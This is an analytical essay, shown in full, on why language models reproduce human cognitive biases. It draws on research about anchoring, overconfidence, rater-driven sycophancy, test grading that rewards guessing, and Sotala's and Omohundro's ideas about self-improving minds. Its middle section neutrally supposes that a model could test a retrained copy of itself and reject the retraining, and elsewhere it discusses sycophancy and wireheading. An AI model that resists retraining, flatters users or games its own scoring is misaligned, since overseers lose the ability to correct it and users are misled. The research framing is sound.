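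Resnik argues that models do more than copy individual answers. To predict text well, a model has to capture some of what produced it, including the writers' prejudices as well as their grammar and knowledge of the world. He points out that "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because most nurses are currently women. A model that learns only from how often words appear together has no basis for keeping the first association and dropping the second.

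Resnik is mainly concerned with harmful social bias, but his argument extends fairly naturally to anchoring. Suppose the training text contains many house valuations, and the high ones tend to follow high asking prices. This correlation is partly sound, because expensive houses do have high asking prices, and partly the result of anchoring by the valuers. A model that learns the correlation learns both parts together.

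Resnik argues that filtering the text may not help much because models also learn from indirect connections. In his example, writers rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but a model can connect them because both often appear near the word "outnumbered". Deleting the sentences that openly express a bias would therefore leave many indirect traces of it. He doesn't expect RLHF to solve the problem either, because developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, which limits how much of the original bias they can remove. Without that penalty, the model may lose useful abilities or produce gibberish that scores well.

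Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinctions he describes. He also assumes that developers pretrain on a huge and largely unselected sample of human writing, and says that his conclusion could change if they stopped.

### What else the text contains

The main objection to the argument from text is that people also write correct answers. Training data include statistics textbooks, audits of late projects, corrections to newspaper stories and thousands of articles on anchoring. To predict all of this, a model has to learn both the correct answers and when a writer is likely to give them.

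The same loss formula supports the objection. Suppose that four fifths of the answers in the earlier example come from casual writers, 85 per cent of whom give the biased answer, and one fifth come from textbooks, which give it 10 per cent of the time. The overall share is still

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

A model that ignores the source does best by predicting 0.7 every time, for a loss of 0.611. A model that recognises the source from the preceding words can predict 0.85 in one case and 0.10 in the other, which cuts the average loss to 0.403. Pretraining therefore favours a model that can produce both the popular mistake and the textbook correction. A developer might get the correction most of the time by training or just asking the model to write like the textbook.

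There is some evidence that this happens. Kalai and colleagues accept that base models repeat factual errors from their training text, but note that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The reversed disposition effect that Malberg and colleagues found is also suggestive. Financial advice often warns investors against holding on to shares that have fallen, and a model that had learned this advice better than investors' actual behaviour would err in that direction. Malberg and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

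Defenders of the inheritance view can reply that knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it. The marketing manager's budget question looks like an office email, not a psychology exercise, so the most relevant patterns the model has learned may well be those of office workers. Resnik similarly argues that what a model says when asked directly can differ from how it behaves otherwise. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which LLMs described African Americans positively but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

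The objection is weakest for self-prediction. A model can learn from its training text how late student theses usually are, and could use this to correct a student's estimate. But that text doesn't show how often a new model will succeed at a given task, because people wrote it before the model existed. When the model forecasts its own performance, it may rely on what people have written about theirs, or on descriptions of older models.

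The argument from text makes inherited errors likely on questions that look ordinary and that most people get wrong. It doesn't make them inevitable, at least when many other writers have corrected them, although Resnik's title suggests that they are.

### Human ratings

In RLHF, developers usually begin by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If *R*₁ is the score of the preferred answer and *R*₂ the score of the other, the reward model's loss on that pair is

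−ln σ(*R*₁ − *R*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 points lower. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to whatever raters tend to choose, whether their reasons are good or bad. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

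*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models rate an answer higher just because it states more confidence. The researchers gave two copies of the same answer random confidence scores, one between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair and low confidence would have been more appropriate.

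This shows a bias in reward models, but not that human raters caused it. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely include stated confidence scores, so the models can't have learned the preference directly from people choosing a confidence score of 9 over a 2. The models may have generalised from a preference for assertive prose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged or uncertain ones. That is plausible, but the reward model experiment doesn't test it.

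Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models' confidence scores varied before RLHF and were mostly high after it. The researchers conclude that standard RLHF makes calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When Llama3-8B, a small open model, answered directly, standard RLHF raised this error from 0.86 to 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered it on four of the six sets of questions, including CommonsenseQA (from 0.21 to 0.17).

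One likely reason is that the model became more accurate. Its score on CommonsenseQA rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and a model whose stated confidence is always near 100 per cent becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right.

The GSM8K result fits the ratings explanation less well. Before RLHF, the model got 12 per cent of the problems right with a calibration error of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98 per cent. Ratings may encourage overconfidence, but something else had already made this model about as overconfident as it could be.

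Raters might also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user doubted its answer. These assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also examined a possible cause that still matters, raters' preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better. They then tested which features predicted the raters' choices.

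Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters would prefer. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, all else being equal.

A newer study makes the effect look smaller still. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs a caveat. They used an LLM to grade the answers in three sets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three sets, the two answers were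 most often equally agreeable.

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. Where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results depended on the dataset. The difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Whether people train models to flatter them therefore seems to depend a lot on which people developers ask, and how.

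RLHF can amplify a weak preference into a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. If agreeableness were the only difference between answers, the reward model that best fits these choices would score the agreeable answer higher by ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.355. If developers then maximise the average reward minus β times the model's divergence from its version before RLHF, the optimal model's odds of giving the agreeable answer are e^(0.355/β) times the original odds. With β at 0.1, the odds grow about 35-fold, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 97 per cent of the time.

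Real answers differ in many other ways, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, though, that a model might learn to associate agreement with reward even from data in which the agreement was nearly always deserved.

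Ratings are also a weak check on a model's forecasts about itself, because people usually rate an answer when they read it. If a model predicts that it will fix a program within the hour, the rater may reward that prediction before anyone knows whether it was right. A rater prone to the planning fallacy might even mark down a realistic estimate for being too slow.

### Design

Developers can also introduce errors through their choice of what to measure and reward. Many now have an LLM, rather than human raters, grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that sound harmless but might lead such a judge to favour flattery. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised criteria led to inappropriate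 agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is small, the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, it shows how a developer who asks for empathy could also get slightly more flattery.

Placing a profile of the user directly before the user's question had a larger effect and required no training. It increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Many assistants now store information about their users, so this kind of error can depend on how a company builds the product around the model.

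Kalai and colleagues make the most general argument about design, which concerns how developers grade tests. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model would guess correctly with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* for guessing and 0 for admitting ignorance. It should therefore guess whenever *p* is above zero, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and the chance of being right is about 1 in 365.

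Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right on average, and scores 70, but it also gives 30 wrong answers with no sign of doubt. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses without expressing uncertainty.

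Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still rank below a fair answer that contained invented facts. They compare LLMs to students taking exams, who also score better by guessing. People learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, but developers mostly judge models by test scores. Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers, and tests for AI could do the same.

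As an example of the behaviour they want to explain, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also reproduce results from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The drop in calibration fits their account, but it fits the ratings explanation equally well, because the later training could have involved both influences.

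The grading argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on any human bias in the training text, but it explains guessing better than overconfidence. A student who guesses on an exam may know that the guess is probably wrong. Similarly, a model could guess on every question and still, when asked, put its chance of being right at 25 per cent. To explain why a model would give 95 per cent instead, we also have to assume that it learned to sound sure in general, or that it never learned to report its chances accurately.

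AI models are usually graded only on how many answers they get right, which doesn't teach them to judge their own accuracy. For the same answers, a model that reports 95 per cent confidence gets the same score as one that reports 25 per cent. If a model has picked up an inflated view of its abilities from text or ratings, it can get top marks without correcting that view.

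## The view that AI systems can be free of human biases

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala discusses two kinds of mind that could run on a computer: uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human minds, and AGIs, which engineers build, perhaps with little resemblance to human psychology. An upload would start with human biases and have to edit them out, whereas an AGI "might never have the biases in the first place". Sotala sorts the biases into three classes by cause, and each class includes errors people make about their own futures.

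### Why a digital mind might lack them

Sotala's first class of biases comes from limited computation or false assumptions. People use rules of thumb that no longer suit their surroundings, or that are the best the brain can manage with its computing power. For example, someone estimating how much a company will grow over the next five years may instead answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and use that as the estimate. People can correct for this by thinking about why growth might slow, but they don't do so automatically. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could rewrite the rule, or use extra computing power to answer the original question.

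The planning fallacy fits this pattern quite well. Buehler's thesis students talked mostly about their plans, as if someone had asked how long the work would take if the plan succeeded. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying on schedule, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A mind that could edit its own rules could require itself to do this calculation, or look at past projects, whenever it makes an estimate.

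Sotala's second class of biases is human-centred. He thinks getting on with other humans mattered so much in evolution that we developed specialised ways of reading their beliefs and intentions, and that we picture other minds as human because we apply these methods to everything else. The brain systems that model other people also overlap with those that process information about ourselves, so we may assume that others resemble us personally.

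Loewenstein found that people in a calm state often overestimate how much self-control they will have in an aroused one. Sotala cites this finding to show that even a mild difference between minds can cause errors. It is an odd example of misjudging another mind, because both states belong to the same person, but it suggests that people can mispredict a future self for much the same reason that they mispredict a stranger.

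A digital mind might avoid the aroused state. Sotala describes Carl Shulman's proposal to save a copy of an upload while it is rested and restore that copy whenever the upload begins to tire. An AGI might not need to be designed to feel boredom. A mind whose motivation never changed would not have to predict how such a change would affect its behavior.

Editing could also make self-prediction harder. Sotala expects uploads that modify themselves to lose their understanding of unmodified humans. By the same reasoning, a mind that is about to modify itself may misunderstand the mind it will become. The two versions could differ in almost any respect, and by much more than a hungry shopper differs from a full one.

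The third class of biases comes from socially motivated thinking. Sotala describes a theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that help them socially, whether or not the beliefs are true. For instance, someone convinced they will succeed can persuade others to join them. People may also use reasoning to justify their first emotional reaction instead of checking whether it was right. A mind without these habits could be much better at finding the truth.

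This class includes poor self-prediction, since an inflated forecast of one's own success attracts allies. A mind that never needed allies would not benefit from this error. *The Selfish Machine* describes a similar argument that AI systems need not develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection didn't produce them. But training can recreate a social incentive without evolution. If raters prefer confident answers, a model gets a higher reward for predicting its own success, much as a confident person gets more allies.

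### Omohundro's argument for self-correction

Sotala claims only that digital minds *could* lack human biases. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a stronger claim, that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to make themselves more rational whatever their designers intended. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Improving itself is often one of them, because the improvement helps with everything it does later.
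2. A bad modification could do lasting damage, so the system has reason to model itself carefully before changing anything.
3. Irrational behaviour wastes resources, so a system that is looking for improvements has reason to remove it.

The third step relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that doesn't act as if it were doing this, for some set of preferences and probabilities, can lose resources and get nothing in return. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $1 for each move to a city it prefers, it will spend $3 going through all three and end up where it started.

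Natural selection and markets also work against such mistakes, but only those that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks this is why people are fairly rational in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and much less so in new ones. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet and remove them if the repair didn't take too many resources. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a slide deck from his company Self-Aware Systems, acknowledges that full rationality takes too many resources for real systems.

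The theorem helps less with self-prediction than with circular preferences, because it requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent but not accurate. Suppose a system thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of finishing a job on time and a 50 per cent chance of not doing so. It will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it finishes on time, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the system is certain to lose 20 cents.

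Now suppose the system gives a 90 per cent probability to finishing a job on time and 10 per cent to not doing so, but finishes only 60 per cent of its jobs on time. Its probabilities are consistent, so the two tickets together cost $1 and pay $1, and nobody can guarantee a profit at its expense. But it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, so someone who knew its history could sell it the first ticket for 90 cents and make an average of 30 cents each time.

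Consistency can't correct this error, but evidence can. In Omohundro's account, a rational agent also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new data. Suppose the system starts with an estimate of 90 per cent, held as firmly as if it had already seen nine successes in ten attempts. After 100 more attempts, of which 60 succeed, its estimate falls to (9 + 60)/(10 + 100), or about 63 per cent. The system has to observe and remember those results, so one that starts each job with no memory of the last would stay at 90 per cent.

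### Forecasting by experiment

People have few ways to inspect or alter their own minds. Omohundro observes that we don't yet understand our mental "machine code", so we try to improve ourselves indirectly, with methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Software is easier to experiment on. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom notes that a program's parameters are easier to vary than a brain's, that software can be copied quickly and exactly, and that digital minds could share memories by swapping data files.

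A digital mind that can be copied could predict whether it will succeed at a task by having 100 copies attempt it. If 30 succeed, it would estimate its chance of success at 30 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 copies, the standard error falls to about half a percentage point. Asking the copies to predict the result would be far less useful, because they would all share the original's misconceptions.

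Having 100 copies attempt a task takes 100 times the resources of doing it once, so this makes sense mainly when the task is dangerous, irreversible or likely to come up again. The trial also has to resemble the real situation. And if each copy ran copies of its own before acting, the process would never end. Omohundro discusses a similar regress in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), where a system thinks about how to think about what to do. He answers that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thought. The same rule could limit the number of trials, if the system could reasonably estimate the value of another one.

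Copies would be especially useful against projection bias. In a talk he posted in November 2007, Omohundro describes someone wondering whether to try crack cocaine, who has to imagine life as an addict. A digital mind could test the change on a copy. Sotala imagines a mind making thousands or even millions of modified copies, testing them over a long period, and deleting those with harmful or useless changes.

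In the earlier example, a model expects to refuse 75 per cent of certain requests after retraining but will refuse only 30 per cent. Testing a retrained copy would reveal the true figure. The original model wouldn't need to predict how its dispositions would change, and it could reject the retraining if it didn't like the result.

Some modifications could cause unforeseen long-term problems, which Sotala proposes to estimate with the long tests. But choosing the best of many copies can produce a new kind of overoptimism. Suppose that none of 1,000 modifications has any real effect, and that test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best copy will still score about 3.2 points above the average. A mind that adopted that modification expecting a 3.2-point improvement would be disappointed, even though every test was fair. Retesting the winner on new tasks would avoid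 this mistake.

Keeping complete records takes fewer resources than running copies. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro describes systems that monitor their own execution, learn from it, and estimate how well their algorithms will perform. Such a system could use its own past work for reference class forecasting. Sharing memories would greatly enlarge the reference class. Bostrom gives the example of a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each has what any of them learned in the previous hour.

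With a log, a system can also correct its forecasts without knowing why they are wrong. If it succeeds at only 60 per cent of the jobs it gives a 90 per cent chance, it can report 60 per cent whenever it would have said 90. This looks like the most practical of the proposals, because it requires only arithmetic and a record of past forecasts, with no changes to how the system works.

With LLMs, the developer often runs the trials and keeps the log. The results improve the developer's forecasts about the model, but they improve the model's forecasts about itself only if it has access to them and uses them.

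### Minds that are hard to understand

Sotala says that overcoming biases depends to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and he cites reasons to doubt that they will be. Loosemore argued that it might be impossible in practice to work out how a whole mind will behave from the rules that govern its parts. Other researchers asked whether general intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or is more like a collection of special tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improving it could be slow and difficult.

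LLMs are easy to modify but hard to understand. A developer can change any of the billions of numbers that make up a model, but no line of code produces anchoring, the tendency to move estimates towards the last number mentioned. Retraining might reduce anchoring, but it might also alter other behaviour, or work only on questions like those used in the retraining. Bostrom's point about varying parameters and observing the effects therefore applies to LLMs, while Sotala's idea of editing a particular rule of thumb mostly doesn't. Sotala accepts that if minds turn out to be unintelligible, they could still improve by systematic trial and error, though more slowly.

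LLMs also fall between Sotala's two kinds of digital mind, AGIs and uploads. The AGIs he had in mind were systems that engineers might build "on computer science principles". Engineers build LLMs too, but largely from human writing. An LLM that has copied anchoring from its training text is like an upload in that it already has the bias and needs to get rid of it.

Sotala's discussion of human-centred biases needs a similar adjustment. He thought that AGIs might start without efficient models of human behaviour, but LLMs start with very good ones and with much less information about themselves. If an LLM fills that gap by predicting that it will work at a human programmer's speed, it makes a human-centred error about its own mind.

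### Errors without a visible cost

A self-improving system can correct an error only after something reveals it. Repeatedly losing money to a competitor is an obvious sign of error, but a system that predicts a job will take one hour and then spends three gets no such sign if it never compares the two figures.

Even a known weakness may not be worth repairing. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that an agent can be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People don't satisfy the expected utility theorem, and they buy overpriced extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI system with similarly small losses would have little reason to become fully rational. The critique accepts that advanced systems could develop the tendencies Omohundro describes, but finds that he needs further assumptions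 to show that they very likely would.

A self-improving system also needs a standard to improve towards. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that AI researchers generally try to make agents as rational as possible but have no unified definition of a rational agent. Self-prediction is an easier case than most, because a system can compare its forecast of how long a job will take with the time the job actually took.

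A more serious problem is that a system with a biased view of itself would be judging its own repairs. Suppose it answers 100 questions, expects to get 95 right and gets 70. When it reviews its work, it finds only 5 of the 30 mistakes, because the other 25 came from misconceptions it still has. It would record a success rate of 95 per cent and conclude that it was perfectly calibrated. Having copies do the review wouldn't help, since they would have the same misconceptions. Sotala notes that human organisations can reduce bias through peer review but can also add to it through groupthink, and a group of identical copies seems particularly prone to groupthink.

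A system could also lose the motive to correct itself. Sotala warns about wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, and may then no longer want to repair the damage. Omohundro argues that the risk depends on how designers state the goal. A chess program that aims to increase a stored count of its wins could change the count, but a program that aims to win actual games would gain nothing by doing so. For self-prediction, this means always scoring a system's forecasts against what actually happens rather than against its own account of events.

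### Learning from outcomes

Systems that learn from results, without human examples, are the best reply to several of these objections. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It never saw a human game, so it had no human errors to copy. It also learned to forecast its own results, because training reduced the squared difference between the outcome its network predicted from each position and the actual outcome.

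This kind of training rewards accurate self-prediction directly. If a system succeeds with probability *p* and forecasts *q*, its average squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

If a system succeeds at a task 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 0.33, and a forecast of 0.6 gives 0.24, the lowest possible. Pretraining on text pushes a model's probabilities towards how often people give an answer, while training to reduce this error pushes them towards how often the system succeeds. The outcomes determine the correction, so the system doesn't have to notice its overconfidence or approve the change.

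AlphaZero had the advantage that chess games end fairly quickly and the rules settle who won. A five-year research project yields one result after five years, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. The choice of reward can also cause problems. A system rewarded only for accurate forecasts could get a perfect score by predicting failure and then not trying. Developers who train LLMs on outcomes also usually start with a model that has already inherited errors from human text. Experiments are needed to determine whether the later training removes them.

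Even a system with perfect records has difficulty predicting its own behavior if it is modified often. Its records describe earlier versions, and the next version may be better at some tasks and worse at others. The more often a digital mind edits itself, the less it can predict from its history and the more it has to rely on fresh trials.

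## The view that such errors come from limits every reasoner has

People and AI systems may make similar errors because both must reach conclusions with limited time, memory and data. Sotala named limited computation as a cause of some human biases, and psychologists have worked out in detail how it could produce particular errors. If they are right, a human-like error in a language model need not have been inherited from people.

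### Rationality with a charge for thinking

The expected utility theorem does not account for the computation needed to find the best action, which can be enormous. A situation with 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any real reasoner has to ignore almost all of them.

Theories of *bounded rationality* start from limits like these and ask what it means to reason well within them. *Resource rationality* is a more exact version of the idea. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives a formula for this. A reasoner should choose the computation *c* with the highest value of

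(expected utility of the best action according to *c*) − (cost of *c*).

Suppose a quick estimate leads to decisions worth 90 on average, and a careful one to decisions worth 95. If the careful estimate takes extra time worth 8, its net value is 87, so the quick one is the better choice despite its errors. A reasoner who keeps using the same shortcut will keep making the same kind of error.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other biases that researchers have explained this way. People may overweight extreme events because someone who can imagine only a few possibilities benefits from including those with the most at stake. Habits may save people the effort of planning.

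### Anchoring as stopping early

The most detailed example is anchoring. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people's estimates stay close to an anchor because it pays to stop adjusting early. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, developed this into a model of how people estimate an unknown quantity. The person starts from an anchor and then repeats two steps:

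1. Propose a small random change to the current estimate.
2. Accept the change if the new value is more plausible than the old one. If it is less plausible, accept it only some of the time, with a probability equal to the new value's plausibility divided by the old value's.

Statisticians use this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. If it runs long enough, the starting point stops mattering. But each step takes the same amount of time and reduces an upper limit on the expected error by a constant fraction, so the early steps help a lot and the later ones very little.

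In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of estimating when George Washington was first elected president. People may start from 1776, when they think the Revolutionary War began, and move forward. A typical estimate is about 1786.5, but the right answer is 1789.

Suppose that each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and that the person would accept an extra 0.6 years of error to save the time a step takes. The first step removes 2.6 of the 13 years, so it is clearly worthwhile. The seventh removes 0.68 years, but the eighth would remove only 0.55, so the person should stop after seven. The table shows what happens if thinking takes less time.

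| Cost of a step, in years of error | Best number of steps | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 2.7 years |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.4 years |
| 0.15 | 13 | 0.7 years |

The bias shrinks when each step of thinking takes less time or effort, but some of it remains as long as a step takes any. In simulations, Lieder and colleagues found that across a wide range of realistic assumptions about this time or effort, the best number of steps was much smaller than the number needed to eliminate the bias. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) presents a formal model in which anchoring can help a reasoner find the truth faster, but also keeps the reasoner from finding it in some cases where an unbiased method could.

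Experiments on people partly support the model. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and adjust more when the penalty for errors is higher. Earlier researchers had found that time pressure, mental load and alcohol also reduce adjustment.

The model is harder to reconcile with the best-known demonstration of anchoring, in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, and their estimates moved towards a number from a wheel of fortune. Nobody has a good reason to start from such a number. Lieder and colleagues reply that in everyday life, a number in someone's question is usually a clue to the answer. Thorstad accepts that people sometimes adjust from an anchor they thought of themselves, but doubts that this explains many, if any, of the early experiments.

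If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, a language model that reasons for longer should show less of it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases, and recorded how many tokens the models spent on reasoning. Anchoring averaged 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores match the human error, and didn't reliably fall with more reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered the score by about 0.015, which could be chance.

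This is weak evidence against the early-stopping explanation for LLMs. Five scenarios per bias could miss a modest effect, and the model whose reasoning Kraishan could best control, Claude Haiku 4.5, used only about 600 tokens on average at the highest setting. Reasoning tokens may also do something other than adjust an estimate. If a model treats the number in the prompt as a useful clue, longer reasoning need not reduce the number's influence.

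### When a biased rule predicts better

Limited data can also make a bias worth having. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo heuristicus* (2009) that simple rules of thumb often predict better than more complex methods, even though they leave out relevant information. Their argument uses a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here is the difference between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method can have no bias but high variance, because it treats accidents of the sample as real patterns.

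Suppose a student's projects last 12 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days, in a class where the average is 10. If the student uses the class average to estimate their own, the bias is −2 days and the variance is close to zero, so the expected squared error is about 4. If they average *n* of their own past projects instead, the estimate has no bias but a variance of 36/*n*. With two past projects, the error is 18, so the biased method is much better. The two methods are about equally good with nine projects, and with 36 the student's own average is more accurate, with an error of 1.

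A rule can therefore be biased in the statistical sense without being a mistake, and Thorstad notes that calling it biased in this sense is not a criticism. The planning fallacy is harder to defend this way, because Buehler's thesis students neglected their past record instead of relying on a simple average. Multiplying a forecast by 1.64 would have taken them a few seconds and removed weeks of error, so the effort of thinking isn't much of an excuse either.

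A language model that has read trillions of tokens has less need for crude rules on familiar subjects, but a new model may have little or no record of its own performance. It would then be reasonable for it to base its forecasts on the results of similar models, which would bias them whenever it performed better or worse than those models. This bias would not come from human psychology, and with a longer record the model would no longer need to rely on other models' results.

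### Sound inferences that look like errors

Thorstad argues that some of the biases researchers report in LLMs aren't errors. He counts something as a cognitive bias in an LLM if it would be one in a person, and applies arguments that philosophers and psychologists have used to defend people. He examines three cases.

One is the Wason selection task, in which participants see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace without a two can break the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Fewer than one person in ten chooses these, and most turn over the ace and the two. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, made the logical choice no more than about half the time and often turned over the two.

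Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the popular choice by assuming that people read the rule as a claim about probability. If aces and twos are both rare, finding an ace behind the two would be quite a coincidence unless aces and twos were connected, so people learn more by turning over the two than by turning over the seven. Thorstad thinks this defence works at least as well for an LLM as for a person.

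His next case is availability bias, the tendency to judge things more common when examples come to mind easily. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, using a dataset in which 85.2 per cent of the interactions were labelled "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20 per cent of the time. After training on 25,296 examples, the model chose "no interaction" 72 per cent of the time, 52 percentage points above that rate.

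Thorstad replies that a reasoner who knows nothing else about a case should rely on how common each category is. By that standard, the model relied too little on these frequencies, since 72 per cent is less than 85.2 per cent. This seems right, and the 20 per cent standard also depends on how many labels the researchers happened to use. If they had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, the "unbiased" rate for "no interaction" would have been 50 per cent.

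The defence of anchoring is less complete. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt showed two programming models a tempting but wrong partial solution before each problem. The models solved fewer problems and copied parts of the wrong solution into their answers. Thorstad points out that the partial solutions were relevant, that nobody showed that the models relied on them too much, and that programmers rarely try to mislead their tools. These points justify the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts. But a good programmer who read the problem would notice that the partial solution was wrong, which the models often failed to do.

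Thorstad doesn't try to explain away every bias. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2024 summary of an earlier version of his paper, he accepted a framing effect as real and undesirable. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) had tested LLMs on a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. As in experiments on people, the models preferred different programmes depending on whether the question described how many would be saved or how many would die. His revised paper lists framing among the biases that still need examination.

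The framing effect in AI models may since have reversed. In Kraishan's tests, it averaged −0.34, and all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to people. The models are still sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. Neither copying nor a shared limitation obviously predicts this result, though Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the original error.

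Thorstad also argues that when agents with minds as different as those of people and LLMs respond to a problem in the same way, they are more likely to have found a sensible response than to have made the same mistake. This argument would be strong if the agents had learned independently, but LLMs learned from human writing and may have picked up human mistakes from it. A program like AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, would be a better test.

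His treatment of training data limits what the defence can establish. He separates the information a system receives from how it processes that information, and sets unrepresentative data aside as a familiar problem that isn't what people mean when they accuse an LLM of cognitive bias. A model that reasons well from a million overoptimistic human forecasts could therefore be free of cognitive bias in his sense and still give an overoptimistic forecast, which most people who worry about inherited errors would count as an inherited error.

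### Missing checks

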